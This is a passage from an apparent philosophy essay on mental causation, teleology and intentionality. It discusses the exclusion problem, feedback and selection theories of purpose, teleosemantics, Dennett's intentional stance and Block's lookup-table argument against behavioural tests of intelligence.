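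| Dualist interaction | Causal closure | His desire is not physical, and his body would have moved differently without its influence |
| Non-reductive physicalism | Exclusion, or the ban on systematic overdetermination | His desire depends on his brain, is not identical with any state of it, and still makes him climb |

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and the Causal Exclusion Problem* calls the exclusion problem the leading objection to non-reductive physicalism. The objection also applies to anomalous monism.

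One reply is that a desire and its physical basis are too closely related to overdetermine their effects in an objectionable way. When two assassins shoot the same victim, either could have fired without the other. A crowd and its members may both block a road, but the crowd blocks it only because its members do, so the road does not have two independent obstructions. Kroedel and Schulz (2016), in *Grounding mental causation*, argue similarly that if physical events ground mental ones, the two either do not overdetermine their effects or do so harmlessly. This removes the apparent absurd coincidence, but a test that also shows whether the desire matters would be better.

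### Multiple realisation and the pigeon

The simplest way to avoid the problem would be reduction, which identifies desires with neural states. The usual objection, known as multiple realisation, is that the same desire can rest on different neural states and so cannot be identical with any one of them.

List and Menzies, in *Non-Reductive Physicalism and the Limits of the Exclusion Principle*, discuss a case from James Woodward. Richard Andersen and colleagues at Caltech recorded from single neurons in a part of monkeys' brains that encodes plans to reach for things. A program used each neuron's average firing rate to predict which of eight targets a monkey would reach for, with 67.5% accuracy, where guessing would give 12.5%. Very different sequences of firing can have the same average, so the same intention can exist with many different detailed patterns. The exclusion premise implies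 that the exact pattern on a given occasion caused the monkey to reach, and that the intention did not.

Yablo's best-known example suggests that this is a mistake. A pigeon that has learned to peck at all red things and nothing else sees a crimson target and pecks. The crimson was enough to make her peck, but she would also have pecked at scarlet, so it would be misleading to call the crimson the cause. The cause was that the target was red.

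Yablo concludes that a cause should be *proportional* to its effect, meaning that it should include enough detail to bring about the effect and no more. If someone in pain would have winced even with a different neural state underlying the pain, the pain is a better candidate for the cause of the wince than the exact neural state.

The comparison with colours is imperfect. *Crimson brain, red mind* objects that different shades of a colour must exclude one another, and that nothing can be a specific form of two different general properties. It argues that the relation between mental and physical states does not meet these conditions. A single brain state might, for example, underlie both a desire for the hat and a fear of losing it. The objection does not affect List and Menzies's test, because the test does not assume that desires are related to brain states as red is to crimson.

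### Testing the desire and the brain state

On their account, C makes the difference to E if E would occur in every relevantly similar situation that includes C and in none that lacks it. Their example is a drug that cures an illness at any dose of 150 mg or more. A patient takes exactly 150 mg and recovers. Taking at least 150 mg made the difference to his recovery. Taking more than 50 mg did not, since 100 mg would not have cured him. Nor did taking exactly 150 mg, since 200 mg would also have cured him.

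To apply the test to the man on the ladder, suppose that neural state N1 realises his desire for the hat, but that another state, N2, could easily have realised it instead, and that either state would have made him climb.

| Possible cause | Would he climb with it? | Would he climb without it? |
|---|---|---|
| His desire for the hat | Yes, whether N1 or N2 realised it | No |
| Neural state N1 | Yes | Perhaps, since N2 might have occurred |

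The desire passes the test, and the exact brain state, N1, fails it. This answers Malcolm by his own standard, since he too required that an effect would not have happened without its cause. Kim feared that the brain state would leave the desire with no causal role, but in this case the movement depends on the desire rather than on the exact brain state.

The result depends on the facts of the case. If, without N1, the man would not have wanted his hat, then he would not have climbed either, and the desire and N1 both pass. Both also pass if N2 would have realised the desire without getting him up the ladder, provided that N2 is too remote a possibility to count when we ask what he would do if he wanted his hat. But if N2 is a close possibility and would have left him on the ground, wanting the hat is not enough to make him climb, so only N1 passes. List and Menzies conclude that the exclusion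 principle, restated in terms of difference-making, is true of some systems and false of others, so philosophers cannot settle it just by thinking about the concept of a cause.

The test also distinguishes the desire from the shadow of a moving car. If a cloud covered the sun, the shadow would disappear and the car would go on moving. But the man could not lack the desire while in N1 or N2, because either state would be enough for him to have it. This assumes that brain states realise desires rather than merely cause them. If the desire were a separate effect of N1, as epiphenomenalists think, N1 could still have made him climb without it. List and Menzies do not allow us to argue that if an effect had been missing, its cause would have been missing too. The test therefore helps physicalists, but it cannot persuade someone who doubts that brain states realise desires.

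It also matters which situations count as similar, and List and Menzies leave this partly to context. They defend their choice by citing Woodward's observation that people expect a cause to have its effect even if circumstances vary a little. Shooting a man at point-blank range, for example, would kill him under almost any conditions. By contrast, in an example from David Lewis, a letter of recommendation gets one candidate a job, so another takes a job in a distant city, marries there and has descendants, who eventually die. Without the letter they would never have lived or died, but we hesitate to say that it caused their deaths, because so many small changes would have broken the chain. A desire is more like the shot, since we expect it to lead to action even if the underlying neurons fire a little differently. In *List and Menzies on High-Level Causation*, Jäger raises two objections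 to their account, builds an alternative on Yablo's work, and doubts that difference-making refutes the exclusion principle.

Kim would reject the whole approach, since he thought a cause must produce its effect, and that production requires more than the effect's depending on the cause. List and Menzies reply that he never explains what production is. If producing an effect only means being sufficient for it under varied conditions, then a man who takes contraceptive pills produces his own failure to get pregnant.

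A defender of Kim could say that production is a physical process, like the one from the brain through the nerves to the muscles. It is hard to see what a desire would add to that process. But someone who says that the man climbed because he wanted his hat need not mean that the desire acted on his muscles alongside the nerves. The explanation holds if he would have stayed on the ground had he not wanted the hat.

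A better objection to List and Menzies's use of the test is that they compare the desire with one very detailed brain state, so it is unsurprising that the detail proves unnecessary. The average firing rates in the monkey experiment are physical too, and they might pass the test whenever the intention does. We could also describe the state of the man on the ladder as "N1 or N2 or anything else that would realise the desire", and this would pass as well. The test therefore shows that we can describe a physical cause in too much detail, but not that a desire is a better cause than every physical state.

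Yablo quotes the philosopher W. V. Quine on a cat that jumps onto a roof because it wants to get there. Quine thought the physiological states that would count as wanting this were too varied for any manageable anatomical description, even if we knew everything about cats. If the same is true of people, only the purposive description identifies what the relevant brain states have in common. But the averages in the monkey experiment suggest that some intentions may have fairly simple physical descriptions.

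### Does it matter which hat he wants?

The object of the desire raises a further problem. The man's duplicate at the other house wants a different hat but moves his limbs in the same way. So it may seem that only what happens inside the man affects his movements, and that his desire's connection with this particular hat is as unnecessary as the detail of N1.

Yablo answers that proportionality requires comparing a cause only with more and less detailed versions of itself, not with every rival. If a cause had to pass the test against all the other candidates, very often nothing would be a cause. Assuming, roughly, that each comparison is as likely to go one way as the other, he calculates a 56% chance that two candidates would eliminate each other and a 98% chance that none of five would survive. The assumption is arbitrary, but the point does not depend on the exact numbers.

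He also argues that a connection with the outside world sometimes explains more than the inner state does. In one example, which he takes from Timothy Williamson, a man keeps digging because he knows that a mine contains gold. If the man had only believed this, correctly but because of false information about where the gold was, he might have discovered the mistake and stopped. Our man's connection with his hat may matter in the same way. If he can see the hat, he will reach further to the left when the wind moves it left, so his state at the foot of the ladder does not by itself explain why his hand ends up where the hat is.

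### Whether anyone can change a desire alone

Woodward's own theory of causation, *interventionism*, raises another difficulty. Roughly, a drug causes recovery if giving it to patients would change how many recover, as long as giving it does not affect recovery in some other way. Doctors use placebos to ensure that patients' hopes do not account for the difference.

Baumgartner, in *Interventionist Causal Exclusion and Non-reductive Physicalism*, argues that this theory excludes desires as causes of movements, and that it does so on weaker assumptions than Kim's. To test whether the man's desire makes him climb, we would have to change the desire without affecting the climb by any other route. But the desire supervenes on the brain state that realises it, so we cannot change the desire without also changing that brain state, which itself affects whether he climbs.

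Woodward (2011), in *Interventionism and Causal Exclusion*, replied that such arguments hold the wrong things fixed, which seems right. To find out whether the total on a restaurant bill made a customer complain, we would not try to change the total while keeping every price the same. The total depends on the prices, so unlike a patient's hopes in a drug trial, they are not a separate influence that we have to rule out.

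Baumgartner argued that a weaker version of interventionism that Woodward had suggested either does not apply to desires and other states that depend on physical ones, or makes claims about their effects meaningless. In *Rendering Interventionism and Non-Reductive Physicalism Compatible*, he says that philosophers have since revised the theory in ways that make it compatible with non-reductive physicalism. But a theory that allows desires to be causes does not show that they are. Any experiment that changes a desire also changes the brain, so a critic can always say that the change in the brain alone caused the movement.

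Philosophers still dispute this. In *Antireductionist Interventionism*, Stern and Eva (2020) respond to a separate challenge from Alexander Gebharter, who had argued that a formal theory of causation supports Kim. Gebharter (2024) traces what he considers the most threatening current objection through Baumgartner's papers to one from 2018, whose title refers to the "inherent empirical underdetermination of mental causation". Beebee, however, is fairly confident that multiple realisation does not stop mental states from being causes, and would choose Woodward's defence if she had to pick one.

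When the neighbour tells the man that his own hat is in the hall, she changes his desire and his brain together. This does not support Malcolm's claim that the man would have climbed no matter what he wanted. If anything, since his desire and his brain cannot change separately, we have reason to think he would have stayed on the ground if he had not wanted his hat.

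## Purpose explained by feedback and selection

Even if the desire of the man on the ladder affects whether he climbs, a physical explanation of the climb still has to include what makes a state of his brain a desire, and what makes it a desire for a hat. Some theorists look for the answer in how a system steers itself, and others in the history that produced it. Both groups appeal only to ordinary causes and hope to explain purpose in living things, which Kant thought human beings could never explain by mechanism alone.

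### Steering by error

Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, called behaviour purposeful if we can interpret it as directed towards a final condition in which the behaving thing reaches a definite relation in space or time to something else. A torpedo that seeks its target is purposeful in itself. A clock was built for a purpose, but its running is not purposeful because it moves towards no final condition. They reserved "teleological" for purposeful behaviour controlled by *negative feedback*, where the remaining distance from the goal corrects what the thing does next.

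A thermostat works like this:

1. The householder turns a dial to 20°C, which fixes the position of an electrical contact.
2. As the room cools, a strip made of two metals bends, because one metal shrinks more than the other.
3. At 19.5°C the strip touches the contact, which closes a circuit and starts the heater.
4. The heater warms the room and the strip, which bends back.
5. At 20.5°C the strip leaves the contact, the heater stops, and the room begins to cool again.

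If someone opens a window, the heater runs for more of each hour without anyone touching the dial. Every cause in this loop comes before its effect. The heater depends on the current temperature and the position of the contact, and the warmth of the room half an hour from now has no effect on it. *The Engineering of Purpose*, a chapter of *The Things We Do*, describes a similar loop in a toilet cistern. When the water level falls, a float drops and opens a valve. The valve in a sense closes itself, because the water it lets in raises the float until the valve shuts.

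When patients with damage to the cerebellum try to bring a glass of water to their mouths, the hand swings in wider and wider arcs until the water spills. A machine that overcorrects its errors swings in the same way, so Rosenblueth and colleagues proposed that the main function of the cerebellum is to control the feedback in purposeful movement. Feedback also describes more exactly the guidance that the unnerved climber's hands lacked.

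Taylor (1950) argued in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* that the definitions were much too loose. They count any change in a thing relative to its surroundings as behaviour, so a still object would be behaving if others moved around it. His more serious objection was that the theory requires signals from the goal, but people search for things that are not there. The man may climb for a hat that has already blown into the next street, and explorers spent years looking for El Dorado, which did not exist. Rosenblueth and Wiener replied in *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior* that he seemed to object to nearly everything in their paper.

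A better answer may be that the goal works through a state inside the system, as it does in a thermostat. The thermostat responds to the room's actual temperature, and the goal is present only as the position of the contact. If the heater is too weak to warm the room to 20°C, the thermostat is still set to 20. Similarly, a state of the man's brain could be the standard that guides him, whether or not there is a hat. But this doesn't explain what makes that state a standard for hats, which was the original question.

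One way to avoid inner standards is to define a goal by the pattern of behaviour. Tugby (2024), in *The property of goal-directedness*, describes theories on which a system has a goal if it reaches some outcome by various routes and compensates for disturbances on the way. These theories have trouble with systems that fail to reach their goals. In an example from Israel Scheffler, a cat crouches at a mousehole and nothing comes out. Her crouching fits both the hypothesis that she is after a mouse and the hypothesis that she is after a bird. A theory could appeal to what she would do if a mouse appeared, but Tugby argues that the most natural ways of spelling this out either have counterexamples or become empty.

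These tests are also too easy to pass. A marble in a bowl passes because it returns to the bottom whichever way it is pushed. Ernest Nagel tried to exclude such cases by requiring several independent variables, but Bedau's *Goal-directed systems and the good* gives a counterexample, a pendulum with a steel bob and a magnet beneath it. Gravity and magnetism independently bring the bob back to rest, yet nobody thinks that adding a magnet gives a pendulum a goal. Requiring the two forces to be coordinated would exclude the pendulum, but it would also exclude the kidneys and muscles that together keep a mammal's blood at about 90% water, since each responds only to the blood and not to the other.

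We also can't just accept that marbles have goals. Bedau points out that a faulty system would then have the wrong goal, whatever state it settled in. Suppose a bent strip makes the thermostat hold the room at 14°C while the dial reads 20. The householder will call it broken, but judged only by the temperature it maintains, it is a perfectly good 14-degree thermostat. It is wrong only relative to what its maker and owner want, and they already have purposes. Ducasse made much the same point about float valves in *Explanation, Mechanism, and Teleology* in 1926. He said that if we call the restored water level an "end" and not simply an effect, we are adding our own interest in it.

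### What the heart is for

A heart that cannot pump is defective whether or not anybody has designed it or wants it to pump. In *Functions* (1973), Larry Wright tried to explain this. On his analysis, the function of X is Z if two things are true:

- X is there because it does Z;
- Z results from X's being there.

Hearts pump blood and also make a thumping noise. Both result from the heart's being there, so both meet the second condition. Only pumping meets the first, since thumping isn't why animals have hearts.

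Because of natural selection, the first condition can hold without backward causation, even though pumping is an effect of the heart. This heart is there because earlier hearts pumped, which kept their owners alive long enough to have offspring with hearts of the same kind. The explanation is therefore consistent with Ducasse's warning that a fact that has not yet occurred cannot explain one that has. Tugby, in *Teleology*, gives the less obvious example of a donkey that curls its top lip as if it were laughing. The movement exposes an organ that senses pheromones, and since this has helped donkeys to survive, it also helps to explain why they have such lips.

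Wright's wording does not quite cover failure, because a heart that is deformed from birth never pumps. Ruth Millikan fixed this in *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984). Roughly, she holds that a thing has the function of doing Z if it descends by copying from things that did Z and exists partly because they did. The deformed heart has the right ancestors, so it is supposed to pump even though it can't. Similarly, the function of sperm is to reach an egg, although most never do.

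The copying requirement also deals with a counterexample from Christopher Boorse. A hose in a laboratory leaks chlorine, and the gas knocks out the scientist before he can mend it. The leak is still there because it knocked him out, and he is unconscious because of the leak, so on Wright's formula the leak has the function of knocking out scientists. The copying requirement rules out this function because the leak was not copied from earlier leaks.

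Critics also object that William Harvey knew the heart's function two centuries before Darwin. Millikan can accept this because her theory is about what functions are, not what the word "function" means. Harvey could identify the heart's function without knowing about natural selection, just as people could recognize water before anyone knew it contained hydrogen.

Selection, unlike feedback, therefore provides a standard by which a thing can fail even though nobody intended it to succeed. It is less clear whether this is enough to explain purpose. Tugby himself argues that functions ultimately depend on goals. If he is right, goals explain functions rather than the reverse.

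### From functions to aboutness

*Teleosemantics* is the attempt to explain aboutness by functions. It starts from the fact that beliefs can be false. Smoke is a sign of fire only if there is a fire, and a tree's rings reliably correspond to its age, but neither is ever mistaken. If a belief were about whatever causes it, every unusual cause would be one more thing it was about, and the belief would never be false.

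For Millikan, what a signal means depends on what uses it. When a beaver slaps the water with its tail, other beavers dive. Most slaps may be false alarms, but beavers go on slapping and diving because diving has sometimes saved them from a predator. The slap therefore means danger, even if danger is usually absent, because selection favoured diving for protecting beavers, which it could do only when there was danger.

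Millikan also has to explain new thoughts, such as the desire for a particular hat, which did not help anyone's ancestors survive. She compares them with the colours of a chameleon. A chameleon sitting on a carpet may show a pattern that no chameleon has shown before, but the pattern still has the function of matching the carpet, because the mechanism that produces it has the function of matching the skin to whatever is underneath. A new desire might similarly get its object from older mechanisms for forming desires. This outline is reasonable, but nobody has described those mechanisms in nearly as much detail as biologists can describe the ones in skin.

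Fred Dretske put more weight on what a state indicates. Suppose a jay eats a monarch butterfly, which is poisonous, then vomits and avoids monarchs afterwards. Before the meal, some state of its visual system already correlated with the presence of monarchs, and learning now connects that state to avoidance. In Dretske's terms, the state has acquired the function of indicating monarchs. When the jay later avoids a viceroy, a different butterfly with similar markings, the state misrepresents the viceroy, and this counts as a mistake because of what the jay learned in the past.

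### Triggering and structuring causes

In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), Dretske used cases like this to explain how the content of a state could matter to what an animal does. Davidson's critics had doubted that it could, since a desire seems to move limbs only through its physical properties.

Dretske distinguished two kinds of cause. A *triggering cause* sets off a movement. A *structuring cause* is whatever arranged things so that this trigger produces that movement. When the room cools and the heater starts, the drop in temperature is the triggering cause, and the electrician who wired the thermostat to the heater is the structuring cause. If she had wired it to the garage door instead, the same drop in temperature would have opened the garage.

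For the jay, the steps are:

1. An inner state, C, occurs when a monarch is present, and so indicates monarchs.
2. The jay eats one and is sick.
3. Because C indicated what made the jay sick, learning makes C a cause of turning away.
4. The next time C occurs, it triggers the turn by its electrical effects.

The electrical effects explain why the jay's body turns, while what C indicated explains why C is connected to turning rather than pecking. Dretske held that behaviour is the whole process of C causing the movement, so content explains the behaviour even though it exerts no additional force on the muscles.

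Someone persuaded by the exclusion argument will say that learning is a physical process too, so the same problem arises one step earlier. I think Dretske's account provides a good answer. If C had occurred with harmless butterflies, being sick would not have connected it to avoidance. What C indicated therefore made a difference to how the jay's brain changed, and we can say so without adding a non-physical cause.

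A harder objection is that this explanation concerns what C indicated in the past. If a surgeon gave a second jay exactly the same connections without the meal, it would turn away from monarchs just as promptly. The first jay's history explains how it got its connections, but adds nothing to their effect when the jay turns away. This objection seems correct, and it limits what Dretske has achieved. He has shown that content can help explain why an animal has its dispositions, but his theory does not show that the content of the man's desire acts on his legs this morning.

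Dretske also denied that natural selection can make the meaning of an inner state explain an individual's behavior, as learning can. Some moths drop to the ground when they hear a bat. Selection explains why most surviving moths have this reflex, but a given moth has it because it inherited the genes, not because of anything its own inner state has indicated. Millikan would say that the moth's state still has content. She and Dretske agree more about what such states mean than about whether the meaning explains anything the individual moth does.

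### The frog and the pellet

Frogs snap at flies, and they also snap at small dark pellets that an experimenter moves past them. The snap is too fast for feedback, and Rosenblueth and colleagues gave a frog's strike at a fly as an example of purposeful behaviour that no signal corrects once it has begun. In 1959 Jerome Lettvin and colleagues described fibres in the frog's optic nerve that respond to small, dark, moving objects. Philosophers have argued ever since about whether the frog's neural state means *fly*, *food* or *small dark thing*.

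Jerry Fodor thought that selection could not settle whether a frog's snap is aimed at flies or at small dark moving things. Nearly all the small dark moving things where frogs evolved were flies, so both descriptions fit the frog's evolutionary history equally well. If he was right, there is no fact about whether a frog that snaps at a pellet has made a mistake.

Millikan replied that the frog's stomach uses the signal, and that snapping helped earlier frogs only when they caught food. On her view, the state therefore means *food*, and the frog is mistaken when it snaps at a pellet. Karen Neander thought the state means *small dark moving thing*, because the frog's visual system responds to food only by responding to size, darkness and motion. She added that a physiologist who saw a frog respond to a pellet would not call its eye faulty. On Neander's view, the frog sees the pellet correctly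 but has the bad luck to swallow something that isn't food.

Both replies cite real causes, so the dispute is partly about which stage of the process we want to explain. It may not have a single answer, which hardly matters for frogs but matters a great deal for people. The man can want his hat without wanting the oldest object on the roof, even though they are the same thing. We can distinguish these desires because he would still reach for the hat if he learned that the chimney pot was older. Nothing in the history of hats or of his ancestors distinguishes them. Similarly, if a frog learned to tell pellets from flies and then left the pellets alone, we would have a reason to say that it had been after flies, or at least food.

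### Swampman

In *Knowing One's Own Mind* (1987), Davidson imagined that lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp while he stands beside it. His body breaks down into its elements and, by coincidence, the tree turns into an exact physical copy of him. The copy, Swampman, walks to Davidson's house and seems to greet his friends. Davidson denied that it recognised them, since it had never met them, and denied that it had any thoughts at all.

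Teleosemantics has the same result. Swampman has no ancestors and has learned nothing, so none of his states has a function. He believes nothing, and strictly speaking his heart is not for pumping. If lightning made a duplicate of our man halfway up the ladder, the duplicate would go on climbing, take the hat and put it on without having wanted it.

Many people find this absurd. Millikan and Dretske accepted it, arguing that some kinds of thing depend on history. For example, a sheet of paper that matched a banknote by chance would not be money. But a shop that discovered the paper's origin would treat it differently from a real banknote. The distinction seems to have no similar use here, because the neighbour could talk the duplicate down from the ladder as easily as the original.

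Papineau gives a different reply, that teleosemantics is a theory of what beliefs are in the actual world, where there are no Swampmen. On this view, an imaginary case can't refute the theory, just as a story about a clear, drinkable liquid that is not H₂O can't refute the claim that water is H₂O. The suspicion remains that the theory has identified how beliefs arise instead of what they are. Dretske's version at least allows that Swampman would soon begin to have thoughts, since he could learn.

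Feedback theories can allow that Swampman has goals. As Tugby explains, they treat being goal-directed as a matter of how a system is organised now, so one that arose by accident could still have goals. Swampman would reach further left if the wind moved the hat that way. Feedback theories describe how a system controls its behaviour now, but they don't easily explain what counts as the system going wrong. Selection theories explain this by appealing to the system's past, but that past makes no difference to how the system controls its behaviour now.

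### Goals of one's own

Some recent work looks for a standard of failure within the organism itself. A thermostat is no worse off if the pipes in the house freeze. Hans Jonas argued in the 1960s that a living thing differs because it exists only as long as it keeps renewing itself, so its own continuation is a goal that nobody has to give it. *Defining Agency* (Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, 2009) builds on this idea to set out three conditions for a minimal agent: it must mark itself off from its surroundings, be a source of activity in them, and regulate that activity by norms that arise from its own organisation. A bacterium that swims towards sugar may qualify. If it swims towards something that attracts it but that it cannot digest, it has gone wrong by a standard that does not depend on its ancestors. On this view, Swampman would have goals from his first minute, because he too must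 eat to survive.

This is an improvement on the marble, but survival explains few human purposes in any detail. The man would survive without a hat, and people knowingly die for causes. Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, instead treat error as a lack of coordination among an agent's interdependent goals and patterns of perception and movement. Their main example is the A-not-B error, in which an infant who has found a toy several times under cover A watches someone put it under cover B, and reaches for A again. On their account this is a breakdown within the infant's own network of goals and habits, so we can call it an error without referring to evolution. They offer this account as another route to teleosemantics. The infant example is closer to human purposes than the bacterium is, although the infant could not tell us why it reached for A.

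### From having a function to having a reason

Ducasse compared a squirrel that stores nuts with a prospector who digs for gold, and held that only the prospector acts with a purpose. Nobody supposes that the squirrel stores nuts because it believes it will otherwise starve next winter. The prospector's desire for gold and his belief that he will probably find some if he digs together cause him to dig. Ducasse added that this would remain true even if beliefs and desires were nothing but mechanisms in the nerves, so he saw no conflict between mechanism and purpose. But he took for granted belief and desire, which teleosemantics tries to explain.

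Part of the difference is that the prospector's belief and desire can vary independently. Millikan suggested that the simplest signals describe and direct at once. A tail slap informs beavers of danger and also sends them under water, and they cannot first consider what to do with the information. The prospector can use his belief about where the gold is to dig for it, to sell the claim, or to send a rival to the wrong hill. He can also get new beliefs without new rewards or punishments. The jay has to be sick before it changes its behavior, while the prospector may stop digging because he has read a report that the seam is exhausted. In stopping, he passes Anscombe's test for having dug in order to get gold, whereas a thermostat with a dead heater keeps the circuit closed.

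He can also give his reason, hear an objection to it, and decide that he was wrong, perhaps even about whether gold is worth having. In *Why Do Humans Reason?* (2011), Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber argued that this ability also evolved by selection, because it helped people persuade others and judge what others say. They argued that this is why people are much better at finding support for their own opinions than at finding faults in them. If they are right, reasoning has a function in the same sense that the heart has the function of pumping blood.

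That may well explain why people argue, but if the ability evolved for persuading others, the reasons people give need not be the ones that moved them, as with Davidson's poisoner, who said he was sparing Charles pain. It also doesn't explain when an objection should change someone's mind, because selection would favour whatever arguments tended to succeed, and bad arguments sometimes succeed. The prospector who asks whether the report about the seam is reliable wants to know whether it is true, and learning that people who believed such reports had left more descendants would not answer his question.

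## Inferring beliefs and values from behaviour

The neighbour who talks the man down from the ladder works out what he wants from his situation and what he does, without knowing anything about his neurons or his ancestors. The American philosopher Daniel Dennett thought that we can learn what wanting is from the success of this method. On his view, a thing has beliefs and desires if people can reliably predict its behaviour by assuming that it has them. His view makes purposes much easier to find than theories of feedback or selection do, and perhaps too easy.

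### Three ways to predict a chess computer

Someone who plays chess against a computer has to guess its next move. In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett (1971) described three ways of doing this, which he called stances.

From the *physical stance*, she would use the laws of nature and the exact state of the machine to trace the energy of her keystroke through the circuits to the reply. This would work in principle, but nobody could finish the calculation. People mostly use this stance when something has gone wrong, as when a repairman says the machine won't work with flood water in it. From the *design stance*, she would ignore the physical details, assume every part does its job, and work through the program's instructions. Her predictions would fail if a part broke.

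An opponent who takes the *intentional stance* towards a chess computer treats it as a rational agent that knows the position and wants to win. She looks for its best move and expects it to make that move. Her prediction can fail even if every part of the computer works, because the program may play badly. But the best chess computers of 1971 were too complex for their designers to predict their moves from the program, so an opponent had no better method.

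To use the intentional stance, one has to decide which beliefs and desires to attribute. Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, gives the rule that we attribute those the system ought to have. It ought to believe the truths that matter to its interests and that its experience has put within reach. A person ought to want such things as food, comfort and survival. False beliefs and strange desires need a special explanation. (Davidson had also argued that we can attribute beliefs only by finding a largely rational pattern in them.)

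In 1971 Dennett claimed only that it is useful to ascribe beliefs to a computer, and dismissed the question of whether it really has them. By 1981 he held that if ascribing beliefs to something reliably predicts much of its behaviour, it is a believer "in the fullest sense of the word".

Dennett claims that something has beliefs and desires if we can reliably predict its behaviour by treating it as a rational agent that has them, a strategy he calls the intentional stance. A lectern seems to be a counterexample. If we suppose it believes that it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there, we correctly predict that it will stay put. Dennett answers that the stance gave us no new power to predict, because we already knew the lectern would stay put and chose its beliefs and desires to fit. With people, animals and chess computers, the stance lets us predict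 much that we otherwise couldn't.

Dennett counts the thermostat as a believer of the most minimal kind. We might say that it believes the room is too cold, but if an engineer connected the same device to a water tank or a train, it would regulate the water level or the speed just as well. Suppose she adds a camera that can recognise shivering people, some knowledge of geography, and the ability to buy fuel from the cheapest dealer. With each addition, the device could do fewer other jobs without changes to its insides, and Dennett thinks its states come to be about heat and this room because they would work nowhere else. This is one possible answer to what makes a state of the man's brain a standard for hats. It doesn't depend on the state's history, so Swampman would have beliefs, but it makes aboutness a matter of degree.

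### What the Martians miss

Robert Nozick raised an objection, made famous by Dennett, about hypothetical Martians who can predict everything people do by calculating the paths of particles. The Martians would not need the intentional stance to predict us, just as an engineer does not need it to predict a thermostat. If having beliefs only means that observers find it convenient to attribute them, then we have beliefs relative to one another but not relative to the Martians.

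Dennett replied that the Martians would miss something real. When a stockbroker orders 500 shares of General Motors, they predict the exact movements of his fingers on the telephone and the exact vibrations of his vocal cords. But countless other movements and vibrations would have placed the same order, with the same effect on the market. Martians who do not see this have not understood what happened, just as someone who thinks an engine can run with only one make of spark plug has not understood the engine.

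Dennett also imagined a prediction contest between a Martian and a human. Both hear Mrs Gardner say on the telephone that her husband is coming home within the hour with his boss, and that he should pick up some wine. The human predicts that a car will arrive with two people and a bottle in it. The Martian makes the same prediction, but only by calculating, among much else, that the car will brake at a junction five miles away and so avoid a collision. The human's success would seem miraculous to the Martian.

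It is less clear what kind of fact the Martians miss. They could calculate what the market would have done if the broker's fingers had moved differently, for as many variations as they liked. They have access to all the information but lack a classification that groups these movements together. The neuroscientist who could predict every movement in a market without being able to count the offers was in the same position. Dennett adds that the missing classification is more than a human habit of speech, because anyone who uses it can predict a great deal from very little information.

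### Real patterns

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) argues that a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than listing the data piece by piece, whether or not anybody ever finds that description. Suppose a grid has 900 dots, each black or white. Sending it dot by dot takes 900 bits. If the dots form regular stripes, ten black and ten white in turn, one can send that rule instead. If nine of the dots are wrong, they can be listed as exceptions. Picking out one dot among 900 takes ten bits, so the list adds about 90 bits, and the whole message is still far shorter than 900. If half of the dots are wrong, at random, the rule saves nothing.

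His main example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are on or off. Each cell's next state depends on how many of its eight neighbours are on. If two are on, the cell stays as it is; if three are on, it will be on; otherwise it will be off. These rules are the whole physics of that world, and nothing in it is hidden. Yet mathematicians have proved that a large enough arrangement of cells can work as a general-purpose computer, which could run a chess program. One estimate puts the size of such a computer at about 10¹³ cells.

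An observer who only applied the rules would have to track trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of steps to predict a move. Someone who realised that the cells were playing chess could work out the likely move in her head. She might sometimes be wrong, because the program may have weaknesses and stray cells may damage the machine, but the pattern she has found is in the cells themselves. Similarly, a visitor to Leibniz's mill might see all the parts and miss what they were doing together.

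The argument has a gap, because she also needs a key matching groups of cells to chess moves. If the key could be as long and arbitrary as she liked, she could read a game of chess into random noise. Millhouse (2021) finds it unclear how far Dennett's theory is committed to realism, and proposes that a short program must be able to compute the interpretation. This seems the right kind of repair. Others have applied the idea in psychology, and Gładziejewski (2025) argues in *Real patterns, the predictive mind, and the cognitive construction* that people learn about their surroundings by extracting such patterns from what they sense.

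Dennett accepted that two good interpretations of one person can conflict. In his example, Brown and Jones both predict what a woman called Ella will do, and both are right most of the time. Brown's interpretation implies that she will kill herself, and Jones's implies that she won't. If she does, Jones can treat this as an occasional error, just as Brown did when she ordered the steak and not the lobster. Dennett thought that if neither has the better record overall, no deeper fact settles which of them described her real beliefs. Davidson had compared rival interpretations to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which describe the same temperatures in different numbers. Dennett thought this comparison understated the conflict, because Brown and Jones make different predictions.

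It is hard to believe there is no fact about whether Ella wanted to die. Dennett allowed that a close look at her brain just before she acted would favour Brown, but replied that looking there means leaving the intentional stance. A critic may answer that if examining her brain can settle the question, the intentional stance was only a way of guessing the answer.

### The machine with a list of answers

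Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, argued that no pattern of behaviour, however good, is enough for intelligence. His target was a version of the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person and tries to tell them apart. Block's machine works as follows:

1. Programmers list every conversation that two parties could type in an hour in which the second party's replies are all sensible. They might use the replies that Block's Aunt Bertha would give.
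2. The judge types a sentence, A.
3. The machine finds the conversations on the list that begin with A, picks one at random, and types its second sentence, B.
4. The judge types C, the machine looks for conversations that begin with A, B and C, and so on for an hour.

The machine gives a sensible reply to anything the judge could type. Block says it has the intelligence of a toaster, because the programmers thought of every clever remark it makes. He adds that it would be just as stupid if it had come into existence by accident. So unlike Swampman, which lacks the right kind of past, the machine in his view lacks the right kind of processing.

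Nobody could build the machine. Block roughly estimates that an hour's conversation could go in 10¹⁵⁰⁰ ways, far more than there are particles in the universe. He argues that this doesn't matter, because a definition of intelligence has to be right about every possible case.

Dennett answered him at a conference in 1978. According to Block, Dennett proposed that intelligence is the capacity to respond sensibly without an exponential explosion, in which each extra step multiplies the resources the task requires. The list explodes in this way because each added sentence multiplies the number of conversations.

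Block has three answers. First, the new condition concerns what happens inside the machine, so anyone who adds it has accepted his main point. Second, the condition is ambiguous. If the machine only has to postpone the explosion for long enough, some compact version of the list might qualify, but if it has to avoid the explosion altogether, human beings might not qualify. Third, other unintelligent machines might meet the condition. A computer could imitate a philosopher by calculating the path of every particle in his body, and it could carry on for years by solving the same equations repeatedly. Block admits that he has not fully argued that this machine would be unintelligent. The case is much less clear than that of the list, because the calculation would reproduce every step of the philosopher's thinking.

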